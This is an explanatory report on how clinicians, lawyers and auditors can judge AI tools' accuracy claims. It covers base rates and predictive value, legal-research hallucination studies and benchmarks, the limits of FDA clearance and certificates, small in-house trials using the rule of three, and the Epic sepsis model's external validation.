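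Participants liked the model card least and the first page of the Model Facts label most. But the label left out how many patients the developers had trained the model on and which patients they had excluded. Clinicians wanted both details and found them in the TRIPOD-AI example. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, which may have affected the ranking. The researchers asked only for opinions, so the study can't show which format participants understood best.

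Above all, the clinicians wanted to know whether their patient resembled the patients in the training data. The paper also gives an example of a tool used for the wrong purpose. INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool, estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment. It gave inadequate recommendations when people used it to guide the choice of first treatment. A clear statement of intended use could have prevented this if those people had read it.

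The clinicians had more difficulty with performance figures. Vendors often report the "area under the curve" (AUC), a single score for how well a tool ranks patients with a condition above those without it. One clinician objected that a tool with a good AUC of 0.88 could still strike the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms for a particular decision. Another said they could work out what such measures meant each time, but "can't immediately say whether it's good or not". The paper also cites a study by Frey and colleagues in which participants did not understand the performance table on a Model Facts label.

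Clinicians who work with AI can have the same gaps. In *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging*, a survey of 19 clinicians, about 80% said they did not know how to analyse a model's errors. Reading a card doesn't require that skill, but someone who doesn't know what an error analysis looks like may not notice that a vendor has left it out.

### A 90% accurate alarm that is usually wrong

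Suppose a card reports 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for a tool that detects a disease, and 10 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have that disease. The tool will flag 9 of those 10 patients. It will also wrongly flag 10% of the 990 healthy patients, or 99 people. Only 9 of its 108 alarms are correct, so its positive predictive value is about 8%. A doctor who takes "90%" to mean that a flagged patient is 90% likely to have the disease overestimates that probability more than tenfold.

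The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. It makes an enormous difference, as the same tool shows in three settings:

| Ill patients per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
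| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Aidoc's test group, in which nearly half the cases had a bleed, was close to the bottom row.

A tool with a positive predictive value of 8% may still be useful. A flagged patient's chance of being ill is 8% rather than 1%, and only one of the 892 patients the tool doesn't flag is ill. That may be good enough to justify a cheap blood test but not surgery. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide to the tool's value, because the tool classifies 900 of the 1,000 patients correctly, while software that never flagged anyone would classify 990 correctly.

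### How often doctors get it right

For *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* (2023), Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues gave a problem like this to 681 French-speaking medical students, residents and physicians in an online quiz. They had to estimate how likely a person was to have Covid after testing positive on a test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The correct answer was 26%, and the researchers accepted anything within five percentage points.

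Only 15% of participants answered correctly. Their median confidence in their answers was 80 out of 100. The most common wrong answer was about 90%, the test's sensitivity, which 38% of participants gave. Another 11% answered about 99%, the specificity.

About three-quarters of those who answered picked the correct definition of positive predictive value, and 68% knew they needed the prevalence to calculate it. The 73 participants who probably had more advanced statistical training did no better on the calculation than everyone else. Since most participants already knew the definitions, a card that carefully defines its terms would not have helped many of them with the calculation.

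This is indirect evidence about AI tools, because the problem was about a Covid test. The participants were volunteers, 401 of them students and only 156 physicians. They were not allowed to look anything up or ask a colleague, as a doctor can at work. But a doctor who feels sure of the answer has little reason to look it up. In the quiz's other exercises, however, participants were less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so they had some sense of when they might need help.

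Even doctors who know the formula must estimate how common the disease is among their own patients before they can apply a card's figures to them. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, which covers four common situations in primary care, residents, senior physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants all overestimated the probability of disease, both before and after a test. A doctor who starts with too high an estimate will trust too many alarms, even if the arithmetic is correct.

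### Misreading a true statement

Readers can also misread entries that contain no statistics. A tool can disadvantage Black patients even if its card correctly says that it doesn't use race, a statement many readers would find reassuring. The California Department of Justice describes an algorithm that hospitals and insurers across the United States used to choose patients for extra care. A 2019 study in *Science* found that it was far less likely to select Black patients. The algorithm used healthcare costs to estimate medical need, and Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care.

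Removing race from the data doesn't fix this bias, because it comes from what the tool predicts. A purchasing committee would have learned more from an entry saying that the tool predicted costs, provided someone on the committee understood why that mattered. Some of the hospitals in California's inquiry had removed race from their data, but did not report checking how this affected bias.

### Whether reading changes a decision

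Some clinicians say that information about a tool's testing influenced them. In *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, an interview study about a surgical risk score, one clinician felt more confident using the score after seeing that it had been validated in other health systems. That is a sensible reaction, but the interviews recorded clinicians' opinions of the score, not whether they used it well.

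*What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers at Stanford and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none. Adding a card was moderately correlated with an increase in weekly downloads. But people who download models from such a platform are very different from hospital doctors, and more downloads don't show that anyone chose the right model, since a card that led readers to reject an unsuitable model would have reduced its downloads.

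Mingels and colleagues call for research on how providing information affects adoption. That research would have the same drawback, because some tools should be rejected. A better experiment would give some hospital committees the cards for several tools, including some unsuitable for their patients, and give other committees only the marketing material. Researchers could then count how often each group rejected the unsuitable tools.

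### Would better labels or training solve the problem?

Better formats help people understand the numbers, but how much they help varies widely between studies. Lakhlifi and colleagues gave half their participants the figures as percentages and half as "natural frequencies", which are counts of people, such as 36 out of 40 patients with the disease testing positive. The problem was solved by 9% of those given percentages and 21% of those given counts, so about four in five still got it wrong with the better format. Lakhlifi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which the success rate rose from 10% to 46%.

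Graphics may work even better. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* describes a study in which 8% of estimates were successful when doctors saw sensitivity and specificity, and 73% when they saw a graphic. But a vendor can't print one graphic that suits every buyer, because the result depends on how common the disease is at each hospital. The hospital could do the calculation once for its own patients and tell its doctors that, say, about one alarm in twelve is correct. That seems more promising than relying on each doctor to work it out from the card.

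Plain language is a weaker remedy. HTI-1 already required it, and ONC still concluded that most clinicians lacked the time or background to use the attributes. It is also hard to know which words doctors find plain. Participants in the Dutch interviews suggested statistical terms such as P values, because doctors meet them in training. But doctors may be comfortable with terms they don't understand. Lakhlifi and colleagues also asked their participants to judge six statements about P values, and the share who judged each one correctly ranged from 28% to 71%.

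Training can improve these skills. Lakhlifi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 90-minute session based on natural frequencies improved how well people understood risk. However, medical schools often teach the calculation early in the course, and most of the quiz participants still got it wrong. Professionals may remember training better if it covers the specific tool and takes place around the time they first use it. One of the Dutch clinicians suggested a presentation on the day doctors could start using the model.

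Software can also enforce some limits without relying on anyone to read them. The AI experts in the Dutch study thought it safest for a tool to refuse to run on patients outside its intended group. Some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves, and one pointed out that a 72-year-old may function better than their age suggests. Opinions on pop-up warnings were also divided, because clinicians worried that they would tire of the warnings and stop reading them. Blocking seems right when a tool has never been tried on a group, such as children, but seems harder to justify for a patient just over an age limit.

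### Lawyers and auditors

These studies tested clinicians and, in one case, users of a platform for AI models. They are only indirect evidence about lawyers and auditors, who read different documents and have different training, though both professions face similar constraints.

Suppose a legal vendor reports that 95% of its tool's citations support the statements they are attached to. If a lawyer asks the tool for a memo with 20 citations, and errors are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one citation does not support its statement. The lawyer has to calculate this risk per document from the rate per citation, and nothing on the vendor's page is likely to prompt them to do so.

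Audit tools usually screen for something much rarer than a disease. Suppose 40 of a company's 400,000 journal entries are fraudulent, and a screening tool has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. It will flag 36 of the fraudulent entries and about 400 honest ones, so again only about 8% of its alarms are correct, despite the far better specificity. Auditors study sampling and may handle such figures better than doctors do. But they don't know beforehand how many entries in a ledger are false, whereas a hospital can often estimate how common a disease is.

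## What do independent tests, regulatory clearance and certificates prove?

A professional who doubts a vendor's own figures can look for outside checks. Researchers have tested some legal and medical tools, the FDA has cleared more than a thousand medical ones, and vendors of all kinds hold certificates. These checks cover very different things, so the professional needs to know who carried out each one, what they examined, and which version and intended use of the tool it covered.

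### The Stanford and Yale study

In spring 2024, Magesh and five colleagues at Stanford and Yale put 202 questions to three legal research tools. These were Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, AI-Assisted Research in Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI searches only Thomson Reuters' practice guides. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4, a general model that had to answer without looking anything up.

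The researchers preregistered the study, meaning they filed the questions with an outside body before putting them to the tools, so they could not later drop questions that the tools got right. Eighty of the questions were general legal research, some of them from a bar exam course. Seventy depended on the jurisdiction or on changes in the law. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 had a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.

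The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes", citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is accurate. "No" is a hallucination, and so is "yes" citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. "Yes" with no citation is incomplete, as is a refusal to answer. The researchers rejected the narrower definition behind LexisNexis's promise because a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet it.

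One of three graders scored each answer by hand. A fourth, who had only the written instructions, scored a sample of 48 again and reached the same verdict on 85% of them. The results, rounded, were:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

With only 202 questions, chance could move the hallucination rates by five or six percentage points in either direction, which is too little to explain the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they contained more statements that could be false.

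Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate mainly because it often didn't answer. Nearly half of the answers it completed were hallucinated. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 across all the questions, so retrieval seems to have helped. But the answers the two Thomson Reuters tools gave weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

Many of the errors involved real cases. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on car searches as good law and linked to the case that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, while reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often after the tool had found relevant documents.

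### The dispute over access

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, didn't cover the Westlaw tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. Critics objected that this was an unfair comparison with Lexis+ AI, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker asked the Westlaw tool why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, a question that Ask Practical Law AI had failed, and the Westlaw tool correctly answered that she hadn't. Thomson Reuters said that Practical Law wasn't meant for researching primary law and that the Westlaw tool was the right one to test.

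The company then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which did worse. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that it hallucinated at double the rate of LexisNexis. Lambert had shown that the tool could answer one question correctly, but one correct answer is very weak evidence about an error rate.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests, on hundreds of real research questions, showed about 90% accuracy. Two lawyers had graded each answer, and a more senior one had settled disagreements. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, suggested that the researchers had included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. Such questions can't fully explain the difference in results, because the tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, probably the strangest group, and still hallucinated often on general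 research.

Dahn has a point about the mix of questions. The researchers chose difficult ones to test whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, and they say their rates don't estimate how often lawyers would encounter hallucinations in ordinary use. A tool could hallucinate on 33% of these difficult questions and still answer 90% of customers' questions accurately. Only the vendors know what customers ask, and Thomson Reuters didn't release its questions or say what it counted as accurate. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Dahn later proposed replacing the term "hallucinations", which people often take to mean only fabrications, with "errors". That would be an improvement if vendors also published error rates.

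LexisNexis objected that the researchers had never contacted it, and that they had tested Lexis+ AI before an upgrade in late April that addressed many of the problems. It also used the study as advertising, claiming in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that Lexis+ AI was more than three times as accurate as the Thomson Reuters product. That ratio fits the first version of the study, which compared Lexis+ AI, a general research tool, with a Thomson Reuters tool limited to practice guides. Lexis+ AI's accuracy was 65%, compared with 42% for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool.

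### Later tests of legal tools

Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, published two comparisons of legal products in 2025. The February report covered tasks such as summarising documents and extracting information from them, but not legal research. LexisNexis withdrew from it, according to Legaltech Hub's *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms*. Thomson Reuters did well and cites the result in its marketing (*Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*).

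The October report did cover legal research and, unlike the Stanford and Yale study, had lawyers answer the same 210 questions without AI. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the lawyers' answers were 71% accurate. Three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored between 79% and 81%, and ChatGPT scored 80%. Law firms and academics graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. For citing reliable and relevant sources, the legal products scored 76% and ChatGPT scored 70%. The AI tools scored 11 points lower on questions that involved several states, and the lawyers did better than the tools on about a third of the question types.

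Based on the lawyers' score, a lawyer who didn't use AI would have made more errors on this test than a tool with a 20% error rate.

Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the test didn't include the products most lawyers use. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't opt in. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the test wasn't designed for enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. If vendors can withdraw late, the published scores will tend to overstate how well the tools on the market perform, because vendors that expect poor results have the most reason to leave.

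Academic researchers can test a tool without the vendor's consent if they can get a subscription. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), Afane, Hariri and colleagues tested the two largest vendors' tools for surveying the law of all fifty states. They used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from someone's unemployment benefit. Lexis+ AI answered 64% correctly and Westlaw 58%, compared with the 50% that answering "yes" every time would have scored.

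The two tools failed in opposite ways. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws in the answer key, while Westlaw found 91%, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. A lawyer who read the cited statutes could catch many of Westlaw's errors, but not Lexis+ AI's omissions. Lexis+ AI also changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. A score may therefore apply only to the setting the testers chose, even within one product.

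Afane and colleagues had an interest in the result, since members of the group had built a rival tool, STARA, which scored 83%. The answer key was also unreliable. It came from a survey that government attorneys take more than six months to compile. The researchers checked 181 laws that STARA seemed to have reported wrongly and found that 135 were real laws the attorneys had missed. They raised STARA's score to 92%, but didn't rescore the commercial tools because Westlaw alone had 596 apparent false positives to review. With a corrected key, the commercial tools would gain credit for some laws they had been marked wrong for reporting, but lose credit where they had missed the same laws as the attorneys. So the gap between 92% and the commercial scores isn't a fair measure of how much better STARA is, though its lead on the original key was already large.

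### How quickly results expire

Magesh and colleagues noticed that the tools' answers, especially those of Lexis+ AI, changed during their study. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released in August 2025. The Westlaw tool of 2024 appeared to run on GPT-4. In August 2026, Thomson Reuters launched Thomson, its own language model for legal, tax and regulatory work (Thomson Reuters, 2026). It trained the model on its own professional information, according to LawFuel's *Thomson Reuters Builds Its Own AI Brain* (2026). A lawyer who quotes the 33% figure today is describing a product that has since changed, perhaps greatly.

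A newer AI model can make more errors than the one it replaces. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference. The rate fell from about 25% in early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These were general models without a legal database, and newer ones have replaced them all, but the rise is still a good reason for a firm to repeat its tests when a vendor announces a better model.

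Rankings of the underlying models come out faster. In Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, updated on October 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56% on a set of legal reasoning tasks. A lawyer who knows which model a product uses can look up that model's score. But most of the tasks supply the text that the model has to analyse, so the score doesn't measure how well the product finds cases.

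*From Process to Evidence* (2026) surveyed the research and found that tests of the products themselves appear slowly and measure different tasks. One study counts hallucinations, another records which answers law professors prefer, and a third measures how well models check citations, so lawyers can't compare the results to see whether tools are improving. Repeating an old test can also mislead, because a vendor may have corrected its tool's answers to the published questions without fixing the underlying weakness. Magesh and colleagues withheld a random half of their dataset for this reason.

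### What FDA clearance means

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer names a similar device already on the market, the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use, and if their technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. A novel device with no predicate goes through a separate route, called De Novo, where the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

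Clearance has some value because someone outside the company has reviewed the intended use and the evidence, and the FDA publishes a summary that a doctor can read. Aidoc's comparison of its alert times with those of an earlier device looked odd as a measure of benefit to patients, but it makes more sense as evidence that the two devices are equivalent.

The predicate, the older device used for comparison, may have been cleared by comparison with a still older one, in a chain where nobody ever tested whether patients did better. Clearance also covers only a stated use. A radiologist who treated the absence of an alert from Aidoc's triage software as proof that a scan showed no bleeding would be using the software in a way the FDA never reviewed. Clearance doesn't rank devices, either. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of software that analyses plaque in the heart's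 arteries, concludes that clearance doesn't establish that two current devices produce comparable measurements.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for clinical trials of every AI medical device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026). They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy or something similar. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

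These figures are probably too low. The researchers found trial registrations mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, which could easily omit trials that began after clearance. A device may also have good evidence from studies that nobody registered as trials. But even if the researchers missed many trials, most devices would still lack a trial of this kind. Abulibdeh and colleagues also cite an analysis of 950 cleared AI devices in which 6% were associated with recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance.

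In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, Cajas Ordóñez called clearance "the beginning of due diligence, not the end". He suggested that practices ask a vendor for the trial's registration number and main measure, whether the patients resembled their own, and whom the trial excluded. A third of the radiology trials and 42% of the cardiovascular ones excluded pregnant women, who still come to emergency departments. The researchers published their full list of devices, so radiologists can look up the tools they use.

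### How many imaging tools have published evidence?

The latest broad count covers Europe, where a manufacturer must put a CE mark on a device to declare that it meets EU requirements. Antonissen and colleagues examined 173 CE-marked radiology AI products on the market at the end of March 2023, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch team pinpoints key trends in radiology AI* reports. They found peer-reviewed evidence for 66% of the products, up from 36% of the 100 products in a 2020 count, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*. Abulibdeh and colleagues found publications for just 12 devices, but they counted only publications tied to registered trials.

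A third of the products therefore had no published evidence, and much of the rest had only limited evidence. The studies still focused more on technical performance and diagnostic accuracy than on benefits to patients or health systems. *Eleven Takeaways from New Analysis of CT-Based AI for Lung Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2026) describes a narrower, more recent analysis of 16 CE-marked products, with similar results. Only four of the supporting studies (6.7%) were prospective, meaning that the researchers planned the study before collecting the data. None measured the effect on patients.

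The most useful evidence for a buyer is a direct comparison of competing products on the same patients. In 2026, Maiter and colleagues tested how well seven commercial tools detected lung cancer on a set of 5,235 chest X-rays, each from a different patient (AuntMinnie, *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection*). Sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8% and specificity from 58.9% to 98.4% (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

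The least sensitive tool missed about 79 of every 100 cancers and the most sensitive missed about 22. Among 1,000 people without cancer, the least specific tool would flag about 411 and the most specific about 16. A hospital that sent every flagged patient for a CT scan would therefore need many more scanners with some tools than with others. A buyer who knew only that these products were legally on the market could not have known about these differences.

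### What certificates cover

Third-party assurance is a report or certificate from an outside body on some aspect of a vendor or tool. Software buyers most often encounter the SOC 2 report. An independent accounting firm writes it under standards set by the American Institute of CPAs after examining the vendor's controls, such as limits on who can access customer data and procedures for responding to a security breach. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

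Security is the only subject that every SOC 2 report must include. The vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which covers whether the system's processing is complete, valid and accurate. The accountants compare the processing with what the vendor said the system would do. They don't grade legal or medical answers. A language model can process a question and deliver the answer to the right user exactly as designed, even if the answer contains an invented case.

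A SOC 2 report helps a lawyer meet the duty of confidentiality and a clinic protect patient records. The reader should check that the report is a recent Type 2 and that it covers the AI product, not just the vendor's older software. The section on exceptions, where the accountants list controls that failed, deserves close attention. The report also lists controls that the customer has to operate, such as removing former employees' accounts.

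ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI. A company that wants a certificate must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, make people responsible for them, monitor the systems and correct problems. An outside certification body audits whether the company does this. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so one certified vendor's tool can make five times as many mistakes as another's. A certified vendor is more likely to have test results it could show a buyer, and the buyer should ask for them.

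In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and CHAI published guidance on the responsible use of AI in healthcare. It covers areas including governance, monitoring, staff training and the reporting of safety problems, and the two organisations said a voluntary certification would follow. Because the certification would assess the hospital, a doctor working there would have some reason to think that a committee had reviewed a sepsis alert and that someone was monitoring its performance. The doctor would still have to ask how often the alert was right.

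A certificate can also be wrong about the thing it certifies. DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates websites use to prove their identity, had passed outside audits before hackers broke into its systems in 2011 and issued hundreds of fake certificates. Investigators then found outdated software, a weak password and no antivirus protection on the servers they examined.

A certifier may examine a company's quality system without testing its product. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, was certifying its quality system. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine the company's business records, although it had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. Most AI vendors presumably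 don't deceive their inspectors as PIP did, but an auditor who never tests the product would also miss an honest vendor's mistakes.

### Who pays, and who may test?

Vendors pay for much of the outside evidence about their own products. They hire the firms that write their SOC 2 reports and the bodies that certify them, and industry sponsored 32 of the 34 device trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found. A sponsored trial can be sound, but the sponsor usually chooses what to measure and has little reason to publish a disappointing result. Magesh and colleagues point to facial recognition and hiring software, where vendor-driven audits missed serious problems with accuracy and fairness. A US government agency now runs a public testing programme for facial recognition, but there is no equivalent for legal AI.

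Customers could provide some of the missing evidence, and a few have tried. The law firm Paul Weiss evaluated Harvey but published no figures, so a small firm considering the same product can't use the results.

Contracts can also limit independent testing. LexisNexis's terms of service prohibited automated access when Magesh and colleagues ran their study, so they pasted each question into the vendors' chat windows by hand, which is one reason they asked only 202. Some software licences also forbid customers to publish performance results. Lawyers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose unflattering test of Oracle's database in the early 1980s led the company to adopt one. Before signing, a firm or hospital should look for such terms and ask for the right to run its own automated tests and share the results with other customers.

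## How much can professionals learn by testing a tool themselves?

A law firm or clinic can find out in a few days of testing whether a tool often fails on its own kind of work. Such a short test can't show that serious errors are very rare, because that takes thousands of cases. Hospitals have far more cases to test on, and results from some hospitals have contradicted a vendor's published figures for a sepsis alert already in use across the United States.

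### A trial that a small practice could run

A small law firm that wants to try a legal research tool can start with questions its lawyers have already researched. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) calls this vetting, which means estimating how well a tool will do on a new matter from how well it does on past ones. The paper is about software that sorts documents for litigation, but the method suits research tools too. The firm has already done most of the work of finding the right answers, though someone must check that the law hasn't changed since.

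The firm could draw 50 questions at random from its files and add 15 hard or unusual ones, such as a question about a recent amendment or one with a false premise. It should score the two groups separately, because combining them would overstate how often the lawyers will encounter mistakes. The random questions give an estimate of how often the tool makes mistakes in ordinary work, and the hard ones show which kinds of questions it gets wrong.

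Before asking the tool any test questions, the firm should write down what counts as an error. The list might include invented cases, citations that don't support the claim, overruled authorities and missing leading cases, with a separate mark for any error that could have changed the advice. Without written rules, a lawyer who likes the tool may excuse its errors. The firm should also decide in advance what result would lead it to reject the tool. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues) recommends a written plan for testing litigation software and says that one page may be enough for a simple matter.

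Someone who won't be marking the answers should then type in the questions as the lawyers would on a working day, leaving out anything that identifies a client, and save every answer. If the firm rewords its instructions until the tool does well on these 50 questions, it will need 50 new ones for the real test. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that results look too good when the same material is used to tune and test the system.

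Two lawyers should mark each answer without seeing the other's marks, then discuss their disagreements and log any marks they change. They will probably disagree more than they expect. Grossman and Cormack estimate that a single competent reviewer finds only about 70% of the documents that another reviewer would call relevant. Deciding whether a case supports a sentence also takes judgment. Repeated disagreement over one type of answer suggests that the marking rules are unclear.

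The firm should record the product's name and version, the date, the settings and, if the vendor will disclose it, the underlying model. If the product shows no version number, the date is the best substitute.

A clinic can test an AI scribe in much the same way, but it must record each consultation, with the patient's consent, and compare the recording with the note. A doctor who checks the note from memory a week later may not notice that the scribe left out an allergy.

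### What a clean result shows

Suppose the tool makes no errors on the 50 random questions. If its true error rate is p and each question is an independent trial, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^50. A tool with a 1% error rate would answer all 50 correctly about 61% of the time, so a clean result doesn't prove that the tool is perfect.

The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For n questions, it is the value of p that solves:

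(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

| Cases tested, with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
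|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Vendors sometimes claim rates like the one in the last row, as the health AI company Pieces did for severe hallucinations. At two minutes per note, one person working full time would need about five years to review 300,000 notes, so no clinic could check the claim with its own trial.

A single error raises the upper bound on the true error rate considerably. One error in 50 cases is compatible with a true rate as high as about 9%, and one in 300 with a rate as high as about 1.6%. A firm that finds one error would need to test about 475 cases in total to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

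Some statistical software gives a slightly higher bound than the rule of three. GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains that the company's program allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%, which raises the bound from 3/n to roughly 3.7/n. That is why Grossman and Cormack's figure for 1,600 clean documents is 0.23%, while the rule of three gives 0.19%. The difference is too small to affect a practice's decision.

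The upper bound is also not a best estimate, so a firm that finds no errors in 50 answers shouldn't conclude that its tool errs 6% of the time. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that using such bounds out of caution can lead to worse decisions later, and that people should combine the test result with what they already knew.

A law firm should be suspicious if a legal research tool gets a perfect score on its test. The Stanford and Yale researchers found hallucination rates of at least 17% in the tools of 2024. At a rate of 17%, the chance of 50 clean answers would be about 1 in 11,000. The tool may have improved since then, but the firm's questions may also have been easier than the researchers', or the people marking the answers may have missed errors.

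### When the calculation breaks down

The bound applies only to the kind of case the firm sampled. Fifty correct answers on housing law are little evidence of how well the tool handles tax. *A Look at the Rule of Three* states that the rule also assumes independent trials. Fifty notes from one doctor in one quiet room are weaker evidence than fifty notes from ten doctors, because the first set can't reveal problems with other accents or background noise.

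Errors that the markers miss also make the upper bound on the error rate too low. If they catch only 70% of the tool's errors, the true error rate could still be more than 8% after a clean result on 50 test cases. Markers are especially likely to overlook a relevant case the tool left out if they both start from its answer, since neither has any reason to think of that case. Comparing the answer with the firm's earlier memo helps if the memo was right.

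An update to the tool can make a trial out of date. Ahmadia and colleagues note that a test measures one configuration on one set of documents, so users may need to repeat it if the instructions, the underlying model or the documents change. A subscriber may not know that the vendor has replaced the model. Comparing answers from one week to the next won't show for certain whether this has happened, because language models can give slightly different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed.

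The firm could keep 30 of its questions and rerun them every few months and after any announced update. If the tool's error rate rose from 1% to 5%, the chance of seeing at least one error in the retest would rise from 26% to 79%. A small retest would therefore probably catch a large drop in quality, but a single new error would be only weak evidence that the tool had got worse.

### The Epic sepsis model

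Epic Systems, the leading vendor of hospital record software in the United States, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). An AUC of 0.76 means the model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't 76% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5.

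In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and reported an AUC of only 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%), and about seven in eight alarms were false (a positive predictive value of 12%).

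Part of the disagreement was about what counted as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had developed the model on cases billed as sepsis, and that billing practices differ (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The Michigan team's clinical definition seems closer to what a doctor needs to know. Epic replied that hospitals can choose a threshold that would catch more cases but create more work, and that in the study's example the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Identifying those patients, about 7% of the roughly 2,500 stays with sepsis, is a real benefit, but the model also raised a great many false alarms.

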